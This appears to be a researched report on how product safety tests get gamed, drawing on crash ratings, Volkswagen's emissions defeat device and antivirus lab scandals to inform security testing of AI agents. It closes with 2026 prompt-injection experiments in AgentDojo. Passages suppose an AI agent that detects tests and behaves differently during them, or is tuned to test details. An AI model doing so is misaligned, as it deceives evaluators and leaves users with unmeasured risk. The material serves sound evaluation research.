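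In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During a test, the software switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

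Both cases involved the approval tests a car must pass before its maker may sell it, not consumer ratings. The rating programmes' main precaution, buying cars from dealers, would have worked against only one of them. A dealer's car would have had the ordinary door lining and airbag sensor, but every Volkswagen diesel on sale carried the cheating software. Researchers at West Virginia University caught it by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. A vendor could likewise build an AI agent that detects tests and behaves differently during them.

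### Harder tests and crowded stars

When carmakers legally build to a test, the programmes usually respond by testing something else. NHTSA added a side crash in 1997 and later a rollover test. Almost every new car had done very well in IIHS's 40% crash for years, but when IIHS put a second dummy in the back seat in 2022, only two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. Euro NCAP added a fifth star, and now also scores how well a car avoids crashes and protects pedestrians and cyclists.

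A programme that stops doing this ends up with scores too similar to rank cars by. Of 353 vehicles that NHTSA tested for the 2020 model year, 73% got five stars and all but one of the rest got four, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They’re Useless* (2021). Lee Vinsel, a historian of car regulation, said in that article that manufacturers know exactly what the test requires and "design to the test". The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019) called the result "starflation".

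If nearly every car passes a crash that most cars failed in 1979, that may be the programme's greatest success. Whether it also reduced deaths is a question for the outcome studies. But when nearly every car scores well, buyers can't use the stars to choose between them. Ratings in Europe were also less different than critics suggest, since only 7% of cars sold there had three stars or fewer. The larger difference was in the range of tests. By 2021 Euro NCAP ran 21 tests, while NHTSA ran five that had not changed in a decade.

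Changing a test takes time, partly because carmakers need years to redesign a body. Programmes therefore announce new crash tests in advance, which also tells manufacturers exactly what to build for. Giving carmakers too little detail can cause further delay, as happened with NHTSA's pedestrian test. The agency asked for ideas on a general overhaul in 2013, proposed one in 2015 and finalised a set of changes in late 2024, to start with 2026 models. A group representing nearly all major carmakers then objected that NHTSA had not published the procedures for the pedestrian test, and the agency postponed the changes for a year, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

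NHTSA released the first pedestrian results on 18 September 2026. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, it announced that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had met the criteria for impacts to the head, hips, legs and knees, but not how many had failed. Each model's page on the ratings website shows a pass, a fail, "pending" or "not submitted". Manufacturers can still decline to take part, but buyers can see when they have.

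NHTSA also began assessing features such as lane-keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians. A car that meets the standard gets a checkmark on the website, but its star rating doesn't change, as Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* explains. Star ratings therefore remain crowded at the top. Euro NCAP went further in 2026 and reorganised its whole assessment into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash.

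In August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping two old tests, a sharp-steering manoeuvre for rollovers and a check on whether side airbags injure people who sit too close to them. The certification company TÜV Rheinland says the agency's reason was that the tests had achieved their goals. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the notice, gives another reason for dropping the airbag test: its results were hard to reproduce and had shown no correlation with real injuries, yet manufacturers had to submit up to 30 test positions for each vehicle. According to the same summary, NHTSA also proposed delaying its updated crash ratings by two more years.

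## Outcome studies: whether better crash ratings meant fewer deaths

A carmaker that designs cars for a crash test gets a better rating, but its customers benefit only if the cars also protect them on the road. Researchers have compared ratings from several programmes with police and death records. Most studies found that drivers of better-rated cars were less likely to die, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the type of crash and the study's method.

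### Why deaths per car mislead

Comparing deaths per registered car is not a reliable way to test whether better-rated models are safer, as Kahane (1994) explained in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, an evaluation for NHTSA. Among cars registered in the United States and built from 1985 to 1987, the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths a year per million cars and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. The Corvette is very unlikely to be nine times as dangerous as the Volvo in the same crash. Most of the difference came from who drove the cars and how.

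Adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the size of the car doesn't solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially a four-door Toyota Corolla with a different badge. After adjustment, the Nova's death rate was 95% of the predicted rate and the Corolla's was 70%.

Weight also distorts the comparison, because the lighter car in a collision undergoes the larger change in speed. The age of the design distorts it too, because newer cars tend to score better in crash tests, and death rates were falling anyway as roads and driving habits changed.

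### Two cars in one collision

Paired comparison avoids most of these problems by comparing the two cars in the same collision. They crash at the same moment on the same road, and once they hit, it hardly matters which driver had been speeding. Who survives depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, the cars' weights, and the drivers' age and sex. Researchers can adjust for weight, age and sex to measure the difference in protection.

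Kahane found 396 fatal head-on crashes in which both drivers wore seat belts and both cars closely matched models that NHTSA had tested. He then calculated how many drivers should have died in each group of cars, given the weights, ages and sexes. In 125 of the crashes, the test dummy's chest deceleration had been above 56 g in one car's model and no higher than 56 g in the other's. In the cars with high readings, 80 drivers died, compared with 68.2 expected. In the cars with low readings, 74 died, compared with 77.6 expected. The reduction in risk was therefore

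1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%

Other ways of dividing the cars into good and poor performers gave reductions of roughly 15% to 25%. The 19% figure probably overstates the reduction slightly, because Kahane chose the 56 g boundary that gave the largest reduction for a sample of about that size. But many other boundaries also gave statistically significant results. He found no significant difference between cars with exceptionally good results and cars with average ones, so the test helped buyers avoid the worst cars but not choose among the rest.

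Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, used a simpler version of the method on Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000. They counted the crashes that killed or severely injured both drivers (x₁), only the driver of the car under study (x₂), or only the driver of the other car (x₃). The relative risk is

R = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

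The other cars serve as a sample of ordinary traffic, which makes the figures for different star ratings comparable.

| Euro NCAP rating | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | R | R adjusted for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Before Lie and Tingvall adjusted for weight, three-star cars did slightly better than four-star cars, partly because the three-star cars were 88 kg heavier on average. They estimated that every 100 kg changed a driver's risk by 7%. They then fitted a straight line to the adjusted figures and got their main result, a 12% lower risk of death or severe injury per star. They found no reduction in minor injuries.

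The four-star row is based on only 59 crashes. The usual formula for paired counts gives a 95% range of about 0.47 to 0.89 for its unadjusted R, much wider than the published standard deviation of 0.03 suggests. The data support a difference between two-star cars and better ones, but can't separate three stars from four. Once there were enough five-star cars to study, police and insurance records showed that the risk of death or serious injury was 23% (±8 points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of death alone was 68% (±32 points) lower.

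Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* compared rated cars in German head-on crashes. Of 495 serious crashes between two rated cars, only 220 were informative, because in the others the drivers were equally badly hurt or the cars had the same rating. At equal weight, the driver of a four-star car had about a 70% chance of being less badly hurt than the driver of a one-star car. The standard error implies a range of about 52% to 85%. Extra weight could cancel this advantage, since the driver of a 2,000 kg one-star car fared about as well as the driver of a 1,500 kg four-star car. A crash test into a fixed barrier can't show this effect of weight, because it resembles a collision with a car of the same weight.

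Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, studied the IIHS test with 40% overlap and found that in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, a driver's odds of dying were 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor (confidence limits 28% to 91%). IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes* gives a reduction of about 45% for vehicles rated acceptable or marginal. The rating was most informative about crashes that resembled the test. When Farmer included all types of two-vehicle crash between similar vehicles, the advantage of a good rating shrank to 34% and was no longer statistically significant.

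### Side crashes and small overlaps

Paired comparison doesn't suit side crashes, because one car is hit in the side and the other in the front. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, instead divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the number involved in such crashes, using US data from 2000 to 2009. This controls for how often people crash, but not for how severe the crashes are. They included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so that differences in death risk between ratings wouldn't simply reflect which vehicles had airbags.

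The death rate for drivers in left-side crashes was 347 per 100,000 in vehicles rated poor, 190 in marginal ones, 136 in acceptable ones and 92 in good ones. After adjustment for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the risk of death was 49% lower in marginal vehicles than in poor ones, 64% lower in acceptable ones and 70% lower in good ones. The gap between acceptable and good could be due to chance, because only 44 drivers died in the acceptable group.

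Both researchers worked for IIHS, whose test they were evaluating, although most of their data came from government records. They also found fewer deaths in other types of crash among vehicles rated good or acceptable, and attributed this to stronger cabins. Part of the difference could be due to electronic stability control, which prevents crashes. They acknowledged that death rates per registered vehicle can't usually be adjusted for such equipment.

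The pattern did not appear among adults in the back seat. *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* covers 411 rear passengers on the struck side of rated vehicles. Of those in vehicles rated good, 1.9% died or were seriously hurt, compared with 8.2% in vehicles rated acceptable and 1.6% in those rated poor. The sample is too small to show that the rating is useless for rear passengers, but it doesn't support extending the drivers' result to them.

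The small-overlap test has produced a much smaller effect. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant. A smaller effect makes sense because small overlaps are only one kind of frontal crash, and nearly all new vehicles had already earned good ratings in the older 40% test. The study covered only drivers, so it did not measure how many passengers died because some of these vehicles had weaker passenger sides.

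Grades also leave out some of the information collected in crash tests. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, Teoh and Arbelaez (2022) examined the measurements behind the grades. Mueller, describing an earlier version of that analysis, reported that lower readings were associated with a lower risk of death, so improvements can save lives even when they don't change a car's grade.

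### Weak and missing effects

Early attempts to validate the US ratings had little success. Kahane blamed a shortage of data, since the test dummies always wore seat belts and few Americans did until states began requiring them in the mid-1980s.

Later null results are harder to dismiss, but they are very imprecise. Between 1996 and 2008, British crash investigators collected data on 1,259 people in frontal crashes similar to Euro NCAP's test. Those in better-rated cars were not significantly less likely to die or suffer severe injuries. The odds of a severe head injury for drivers of cars with an "orange" head-protection rating were 0.8 times those for drivers of cars with the best rating, with a range from 0.3 to 2.1. That range is consistent with a benefit as large as the Swedish one, and with no benefit.

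Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk*, compared differently rated versions of the same vehicle model, reasoning that successive versions attract similar drivers. Drivers of passenger cars with one to four stars from NHTSA had a significantly higher risk of death than drivers of cars with five. Among trucks, the ratings were not a useful predictor of driver deaths. According to VCU's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), an announcement from the researchers' university, trucks with the worst rating had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best. A test may be valid for one class of product but not another, which is a reason to validate tests of coding agents and email agents separately.

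Critics of the US programme also argue that carmakers have spent decades tuning belts and airbags to a single severe crash. In government investigators' data, a belted driver's risk of serious injury or death in a frontal crash was 1.66% in models from 1961 to 1989 and 1.39% in models from 2010 to 2021. The standard errors are about a third of a percentage point or more, so the risk could have halved or not fallen at all. The critics add that nearly half of severe injuries happen in crashes with a speed change below 25 mph, where a structure stiffened for the test might do harm.

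Lie and Tingvall looked for that harm and found none in crashes up to 10% milder than average, but their method could not assess very mild crashes. Kahane's evidence on older and newer cars is also more favourable than the overall trend. In 241 head-on crashes between a car from model years 1979–82 and one from 1983–91, the risk of death was 22% lower in the newer car after the usual adjustments.

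A low number of injuries in crashes like a test doesn't discredit the test either. In a sample of frontal crashes that IIHS studied, only 6% of the occupants were in full-width impacts like the one in NHTSA's test, and none of those occupants died, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*. This may mean that such crashes are rare, or that carmakers have largely solved the problem the test posed.

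### Prediction, improvement and purchases

These studies mostly test whether ratings predict which cars are safer. Paired comparisons give the best evidence that they do, and death rates per crash and comparisons within a model line add some support. Ratings predict safety for groups of cars, but not necessarily for any two models. Their accuracy also depends on how carmakers earn them. Lie and Tingvall point out that companies with high safety standards generally do well in Euro NCAP, which could by itself explain why ratings correlate with safety. A car designed entirely for the test might do well in it but badly on the road. A rating that was valid before vendors began tuning to it therefore needs to be checked again afterwards.

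The claim that ratings made carmakers improve their cars needs different evidence. Between model years 1979–82 and 1987–91, the share of cars with a poor combined score in NHTSA's test fell from 49% to 9%, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on crashes fell by 24%. Kahane did not attribute all of this to the ratings, because the law had also begun to require automatic protection such as airbags. The lopsided Toyota RAV4 and the reinforced crew cab of the Ford F-150 are better evidence that carmakers responded to a rating, because Toyota and Ford strengthened what IIHS tested and left other parts weaker. Together with the 12% reduction that Teoh and Monfort found, these cases suggest that even improvements aimed narrowly at a test saved some drivers' lives.

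NHTSA says its programme is supposed to work through market incentives, but death records can't show whether ratings changed what people bought. A suitable study would compare the change in a model's sales after its rating came out with the change for similar models that got no new rating. Rover's withdrawal of the 100 is suggestive, but it is one case involving an old design. Carmakers may also improve their cars because they fear bad publicity, even if few buyers look at the ratings.

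### What agent security lacks

Researchers could check crash ratings against real deaths because deaths are hard to miss, the US government has recorded every fatal head-on collision since 1975, and a vehicle's identification number shows which car model was involved. Agent security has no comparable register. Users may never notice a hijack, and an investigator who finds one may not know which model version, permissions and safeguards were in use at the time.

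The forces in a head-on collision at a given speed also stay the same from one decade to the next, which gave researchers time to collect enough cases. IIHS introduced the small-overlap test in 2012, and the study of its effect on driver deaths came out in 2023. An agent vendor, by contrast, may replace its model several times in one year while attackers develop new methods.

The hardest difference to overcome is that attackers choose what to attack and how. When Toyota reinforced only the driver's side of the RAV4, passenger-side crashes did not become more common as a result. If a ranking shows that an agent resists malicious web pages but not malicious emails, however, attackers can switch to email. They may also concentrate on the most popular agent, which could then be hijacked more often than a less secure rival with few users.

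In a head-on crash, the two drivers' risks can be compared after adjusting for weight, age and sex. A roughly similar paired comparison is possible when agents from two vendors read the same malicious web page and only one obeys it. But if the attacker developed the text by trying it on one of the agents, that agent faced the harder attack, so an investigator would have to know how the attacker had prepared to compare them fairly.

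## Case record: how antivirus comparisons were gamed and disputed

Antivirus software is a closer parallel to AI agents than cars are. Virus writers change their methods when a product blocks them, vendors update their products constantly, and much of a modern product runs on servers that the vendor controls. Independent labs have compared antivirus products since the 1990s. Some vendors have tuned their products to the tests, and others have used licence terms or the courts to try to keep results from being published.

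### From virus lists to live attacks

The first antivirus programs mostly looked for signatures, which are short patterns of code from known viruses. Labs compared them by scanning a folder of viruses with each product and counting how many it found. The result depended heavily on the folder, which might be too small or hold files that nobody had checked. In 1993 the WildList Organization therefore proposed a shared list of viruses that security professionals had confirmed on users' computers. The list changed only once a month, so it could miss what was spreading at the time (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*).

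Virus Bulletin, a British testing body, gave its VB100 award to products that detected every file on the WildList and raised no false alarms on a collection of clean files. Vendors could prepare for the test. In the round that *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* (2015) describes, the list came out on 17 June and vendors had until 24 June to submit their products, which Virus Bulletin said gave them "ample time to ensure their detection was up to scratch".

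With a week's notice, a vendor can add a signature for each listed file and score 100%, even if its product would miss a slightly changed version of the same virus. The award was still useful, because a product that misses well-known viruses after a week's warning has a serious problem. But many products scored 100%, so the award couldn't show buyers which one was best against new viruses. It also didn't measure whether a product could stop a malicious program that was already running. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2017) explains that its tests had always measured how well products scan files.

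Even without advance notice, a collection of viruses quickly loses its value as a test. The Austrian lab AV-Comparatives sends vendors the files their products missed. In one *File Detection Test*, it checked how many of these files the vendors had later learned to detect. Some had added all of them and would now score 100% on the old collection, while six had added about 90%. Security firms share so many files with each other that most viruses become known even when the tester sends nothing. One well-known vendor that hadn't taken part, and so hadn't received any files from the lab, had also added about 90% of its misses within 100 days.

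Labs responded with live tests. AV-Comparatives' *Whole Product Dynamic “Real-World” Protection Test* (2015) automatically exposed dozens of products to hundreds of malicious web addresses a day, with their protections switched on. A product passed if it kept the computer from being infected, whether by blocking the address, catching the download or stopping the program after it started. Vendors can't memorise an attack that has only just appeared. But malicious sites soon vanish, so nobody can rerun the test to settle a dispute.

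Antivirus scores cluster near the top of the scale, as crash ratings did. In AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2016*, 12 of 19 products detected 99.9% of about 123,000 files, and the worst product detected 99.0%. That gap of 0.9 percentage points means the worst product missed about ten times as many files as each of the leaders.

AV-Comparatives (2026) now tests slightly more than 10,000 files and then removes some that every product detected, oldest first, until 10,000 are left. This can't change the ranking, because every product loses the same number of detections and keeps all its misses. Live tests now sort products into fairly broad groups. In AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, seven of 20 products reached the highest award level, and the lab marked products down for too many false alarms.

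### Consumer Reports makes its own viruses

In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tried another way to test how antivirus products handle unfamiliar viruses. With consultants from Independent Security Evaluators, it created 5,500 variants of known viruses, in effect a large held-out test set, and tried them on 12 products. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, which publishes the magazine, defended the idea in Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*, arguing that vendors can't update signatures instantly, so users need products that can recognise a virus before its signature arrives.

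The antivirus industry almost unanimously opposed creating viruses to test products. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said in *Test company creates malware* (2006) that testers had no need to do so, because criminals were already writing plenty of new ones. When the research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called the method fair and rigorous, the antivirus researcher David Harley replied with a sarcastic open letter, *AV Testing SANS virus creation* (2006).

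Part of the objection was ethical, because most antivirus companies had a rule against creating viruses, and a virus can escape from a lab and spread. *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing*, a post on an antivirus vendor's Sunbelt Blog, raised the more serious scientific objection. It questioned whether the altered viruses still worked and argued that another lab should have checked them. If an alteration breaks a virus, a product is right to ignore it, but the test counts that as a miss.

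Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review* describes an alternative that critics proposed, which is to test a three-month-old copy of a product on real viruses that appeared during those three months. The vendor can't have seen those viruses when it released that copy, and nobody has to create a virus. But the score then applies to an outdated product, and the method doesn't work well for software that queries the vendor's servers, because the vendor will have updated them to recognize the viruses by then.

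The critics were right that Consumer Reports needed to verify its variants. Hawes's argument that enough new viruses existed is weaker, since vendors may have got many of them before testers did. Testers of AI agents can write new attacks with less danger, because most prompt injections don't copy themselves. The testers still have to check that each attack can work on at least one agent, because otherwise its failure isn't evidence that an agent's defences work.

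### Qihoo 360's two configurations

In March 2015 the Chinese vendors Qihoo 360 and Tencent ranked among the top six in results from the German lab AV-TEST, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015). By early May both had lost their rankings.

Qihoo's product contained two detection engines, its own QVM and one from Bitdefender. On 30 April, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly announced that Qihoo had submitted copies for testing with Bitdefender on and QVM off. Customers in Qihoo's main markets got QVM on and Bitdefender off by default. iTnews' *Chinese security vendor caught cheating in AV test* quotes the labs' conclusion that the customers' settings gave "considerably lower" protection and more false alarms across all their test data.

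According to the labs' statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, Qihoo first confirmed some smaller adjustments for testing. It had switched on detection of cracked software and licence key generators, and had directed online lookups to servers near the labs. It confirmed the difference between the engines only after several more requests. The labs revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year.

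South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo denied sending the labs a different version of the software, then withdrew from all three labs' tests. In a statement reposted on the trading forum MQL5, Qihoo accepted that the settings differed but said it had declared them when it submitted the product. In Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, it said that all Chinese vendors adjusted their products for Western labs because Western users behave differently online.

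The first reply may be literally true, since users could switch engines in the settings of the same program. But most people keep the default settings, so they can learn little about their own protection from a score for other settings. Different defaults for different countries could be reasonable if Western customers received the tested settings. If Qihoo declared its configuration, the labs are partly to blame for publishing the scores without comparing the submitted copy with the public download.

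During the investigation, the labs also found test-related flags in two other companies' products. Both companies gave good reasons for the flags, and the labs found that they gave no significant advantage. In some cases they seemed to make the results worse. Code that refers to a test is therefore a reason to investigate, but testers also need to measure its effect on the results.

### Tencent and the renamed tools

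The labs accused Tencent of a different kind of tuning a few days later. Antivirus software slows a computer down by scanning files as programs use them, so labs also run performance tests, which time ordinary tasks with the product installed. Tencent's software had a whitelist of programs that it didn't scan. One of the testers told The Register (2015) that the whitelist seemed to change whenever the labs changed the applications in their tests. He thought Tencent had learned about the changes from data that each installed copy sent back to the company.

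The labs confirmed this by renaming the test tools and running them again, after which Tencent's performance fell significantly, according to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. The tools did the same work under their new names, so the product must have been responding to the old names.

Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* reports that Tencent had included the same optimisations in widely distributed versions of its software, and that they could weaken its protection. Unlike Qihoo's customers, Tencent's therefore had the product that was tested, and a lab that downloaded it anonymously would have got the same misleading result. In this respect the case resembles that of Volkswagen's emissions software. Tencent lost its 2015 awards, but by September 2016 it was back in AV-Comparatives' tests, where it was one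 of the 12 products that detected 99.9% of files.

Tests of AI agents that run on a vendor's servers can leak in the same way. Testers can use the labs' remedy by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a fictional company or the address of a test website. If attacks then succeed much more often, the vendor may have tuned the agent to the original details.

### Copied verdicts

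A tester can decide whether a file is malicious by counting how many antivirus products flag it. In 2010 the Russian vendor Kaspersky showed that this count can be misleading. It created ten harmless files and reported them as malicious to VirusTotal, a service that collects different products' verdicts on a file and shares them with security companies. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten files dangerous, and up to 14 had flagged the same file, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News.

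*Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors* reproduces a later statement in which Kaspersky gives the number of files as 20. Both figures could be right if Kaspersky flagged only half of the files it uploaded. Kaspersky said it wanted to draw attention to companies that blocked files only because other vendors did, without examining what the files did. Panda Security, a rival, agreed that false alarms spread between products across the industry. But it complained that journalists had concluded that everyone copied Kaspersky, when Kaspersky's own product was vulnerable to the same problem.

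Agreement among several products is strong evidence only if they reach their verdicts independently. Suppose each of five products wrongly flags one clean file in a hundred. If their errors are independent, all five will wrongly flag the same file once in ten billion clean files, but if four of them copy the fifth, all five will do so once in a hundred.

A lab that relies on such a count would put Kaspersky's harmless files in its virus collection. A product that examined the files and correctly left them alone would then lose points, while products that copied the verdict would gain them. The lab would also miss a new virus that only one product had recognised, so that product's vendor would get no credit for finding it.

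The experiment was small, came from a company with an interest in the result, and doesn't show how many errors any real test contained. The weakness can also be exploited. In 2015 Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky had secretly tried to make rivals' products flag harmless files, which Kaspersky denied. A tester who lets several AI models vote on whether an attack on an agent succeeded has a similar problem, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. It is more reliable to check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file.

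### Who may test, and who may publish

A fair test is of little use if the vendor can block its publication. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, used licence terms that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The company invoked these terms after *Network World* magazine published an unfavourable review of its firewall in 1999. New York's attorney general sued, and in *People v. Network Associates* (2003) a state court ordered the company to stop using the wording.

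The court ruled on the fairly narrow ground that the company had presented the ban as "rules and regulations", which could mislead customers into thinking that the law, and not just the company, forbade them to publish. It did not hold that every licence term against benchmarking is invalid, so other vendors could still try to restrict tests with clearer wording.

Vendors can also make their products hard to buy. For a test in February 2016, AV-Comparatives and the British lab MRG Effitas tried to get a licence for a product from Cylance, a newer security company, through dealers in Italy and Austria. Neither dealer got one, even when it asked for a regular sale, and the labs obtained access through a third party. Their *Product Comparative Test* (2016) suggested that newer vendors were avoiding tests so they could keep attracting customers with unproven claims. The labs had an interest in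 saying this because testing is their business, but a vendor confident of its results would have had little reason to make its product so hard to buy.

The American lab NSS Labs had a longer dispute with the security company CrowdStrike. NSS tested a copy of CrowdStrike's Falcon product that it had obtained through a reseller. In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued and asked a federal court to block publication. The judge refused, and NSS published the unfavourable results at a large industry conference. The companies settled in 2019. According to TechTarget, NSS apologised and issued a corrective statement acknowledging that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features enabled.

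An apology in a settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* also reports that NSS conceded the test was inaccurate. The Falcon and Qihoo cases show opposite risks. A vendor that configures its own product may give the tester better settings than customers get, while a tester working without the vendor may leave important defences off. To reduce both risks, the tester could obtain the product independently, publish the full configuration and let the vendor point out mistakes before publication of the results.

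Meanwhile, in September 2018, NSS had filed its own antitrust lawsuit against three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Vendors and testers had founded AMTSO in 2008, partly to "improve the business conditions" for testing, and its members had recently adopted a testing standard. NSS alleged that the vendors were using this officially voluntary standard to boycott labs that didn't follow it. The Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices* reports that NSS also accused the vendors of using licence agreements to restrict comparative tests. CrowdStrike, Symantec and AMTSO denied the allegations.

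Vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO, according to Schwabe's *Ruling dismisses antitrust claims against AMTSO*, so the accusation had some initial plausibility. The court dismissed the case in August 2019. TechTarget reported that the court found NSS had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market, or that ESET and AMTSO had taken part in it. Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019), say that NSS filed an amended complaint in October and dropped it on 3 December, the day before its reply to the defendants was due.

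NSS Labs (2019) emphasised that it had dropped the case "without prejudice", meaning it could sue again. The court never heard evidence on whether the boycott had happened. AMTSO then demanded that NSS reimburse AMTSO's legal fees. NSS closed in 2020 and returned in 2026.

### Test scores and infections

A comparison of antivirus products should predict whose customers will get fewer infections. There is much less evidence for this than there is for crash tests. In *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (2013), Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues describe what they call the first field study of antivirus software with real users. They sold 50 people in Montreal laptops with the same Trend Micro antivirus product and refunded those who completed the study. Participants used the laptops as they liked for four months, and the researchers examined each machine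 monthly for anything the antivirus had missed.

The product detected 95 different threats, on 38% of the laptops. The researchers found 20 more suspicious files that it had missed. In their 2018 analysis they put the product's efficacy, the share of threats it detected, at 95 out of 115, or 83%. Two labs had given Trend Micro 98% and 99% for the same period, so the product seemed to do much worse in ordinary use. But the size of the gap depends on what counts as a threat:

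| Missed files counted as threats | Number missed | Share of threats detected |
|---|---|---|
| All suspicious files | 20 | 83% |
| Adware and a fake antivirus program | 8 | 92% |
| The fake antivirus program only | 1 | 99% |

The first two results are Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues' own, and the third follows from their data. The third isn't quite a like-for-like figure, because a few of the 95 detected threats were also adware. Still, most of the missed files were browser toolbars and similar programs that users had installed without realising it. Months later the Trend Micro product still didn't flag any of the 19 files the researchers had captured, which suggests that Trend Micro may not have regarded them as threats. The researchers were not entirely sure either, since in 2013 they had classed two of the 20 files as clean.

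The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Trend Micro helped fund it. One participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, so the result depends heavily on a few people's habits. Most importantly, all participants had the same product, so the study can't show whether products with higher lab scores let through fewer infections.

The researchers estimated that comparing products would take at least 200 participants per product for four months. At the rate in the Montreal study, 200 people would encounter about 460 threats in that time. That is enough to distinguish a product that stops 90% of threats from one that stops 98%, but too few to distinguish 98% from 99%. Products often differ by that little in lab tests.

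Larger datasets are harder to interpret. In 2009 the security company SurfRight reported on about 107,000 people who had used its scanner, and found infections on 32% of computers with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of computers without it. People often run such a scanner because they already suspect an infection, so neither figure represents computers in general. The study also compared computers with and without antivirus software, which doesn't show whether products with higher test scores protect better.

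A study by Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, two of whom had worked on malware protection at Microsoft, came closer to comparing products in real use. They used data from Microsoft's malware removal tool and its Defender antivirus, which run on very many Windows computers. This gave them a large sample, but they had to rely on Microsoft's software to recognise the infections that competing products missed. The ranking of the products changed considerably with the users' age, gender and socio-economic status, probably because people in different groups visit different sites and install different programs, and so encounter different threats. A single overall ranking would therefore have led some users to choose the wrong product.

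## Controlled experiments: how much the ranking depends on configuration

The Qihoo and Falcon disputes were about which settings a lab should test. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how much these choices matter for AI agents by changing one part of the set-up and keeping the rest fixed. One moved the attack to a different entry point, another rewrote the system prompt, and the third swapped models inside two browser agents.

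### The same attack in two places

An agent's model reads a tool's description before using the tool and reads its output afterwards. An attacker who controls a tool, such as a third-party plug-in, can hide instructions in either. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo by putting exactly the same text in such a tool's description or in its output. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the success criterion stayed the same.

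They then counted how many pairs of models swapped order. Here is how the count works for three invented models:

| Model | Attack success, tool output | Attack success, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 40% |
| Y | 20% | 30% |
| Z | 50% | 60% |

X is safer than Y when the attack is in the output, but Y is safer when it is in the description, so their order reverses. Z is the least safe in both columns, so its order relative to X and Y doesn't change. One of the three pairs has reversed, which gives a reversal rate of 33%. The rate is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for opposite rankings, and 50% on average for unrelated rankings.

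The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs (44.9%) changed order between attacks in tool outputs and attacks in tool descriptions. A buyer who knew the ranking for one entry point would therefore have known very little about the ranking for the other. Gemini 3 Flash fell from second-safest to last, because attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% in descriptions. GPT-4.1 rose from twelfth to third, with success rates of 54.9% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in tool outputs, but attacks in descriptions succeeded 29.4% of the time on average.

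A reversal counts the same whether the models are half a point apart or fifty. In the per-model results, 18 of the 35 reversals were between models more than ten points apart in both places, so about half were large. The rate also depends on which models the researchers chose. Gemini 3 Flash was in 11 reversals, and without it the rate falls to 24 of 66 pairs, or 36%. The published 95% range of 39.7% to 52.6% doesn't cover this uncertainty because it comes from resampling the test runs, not the models.

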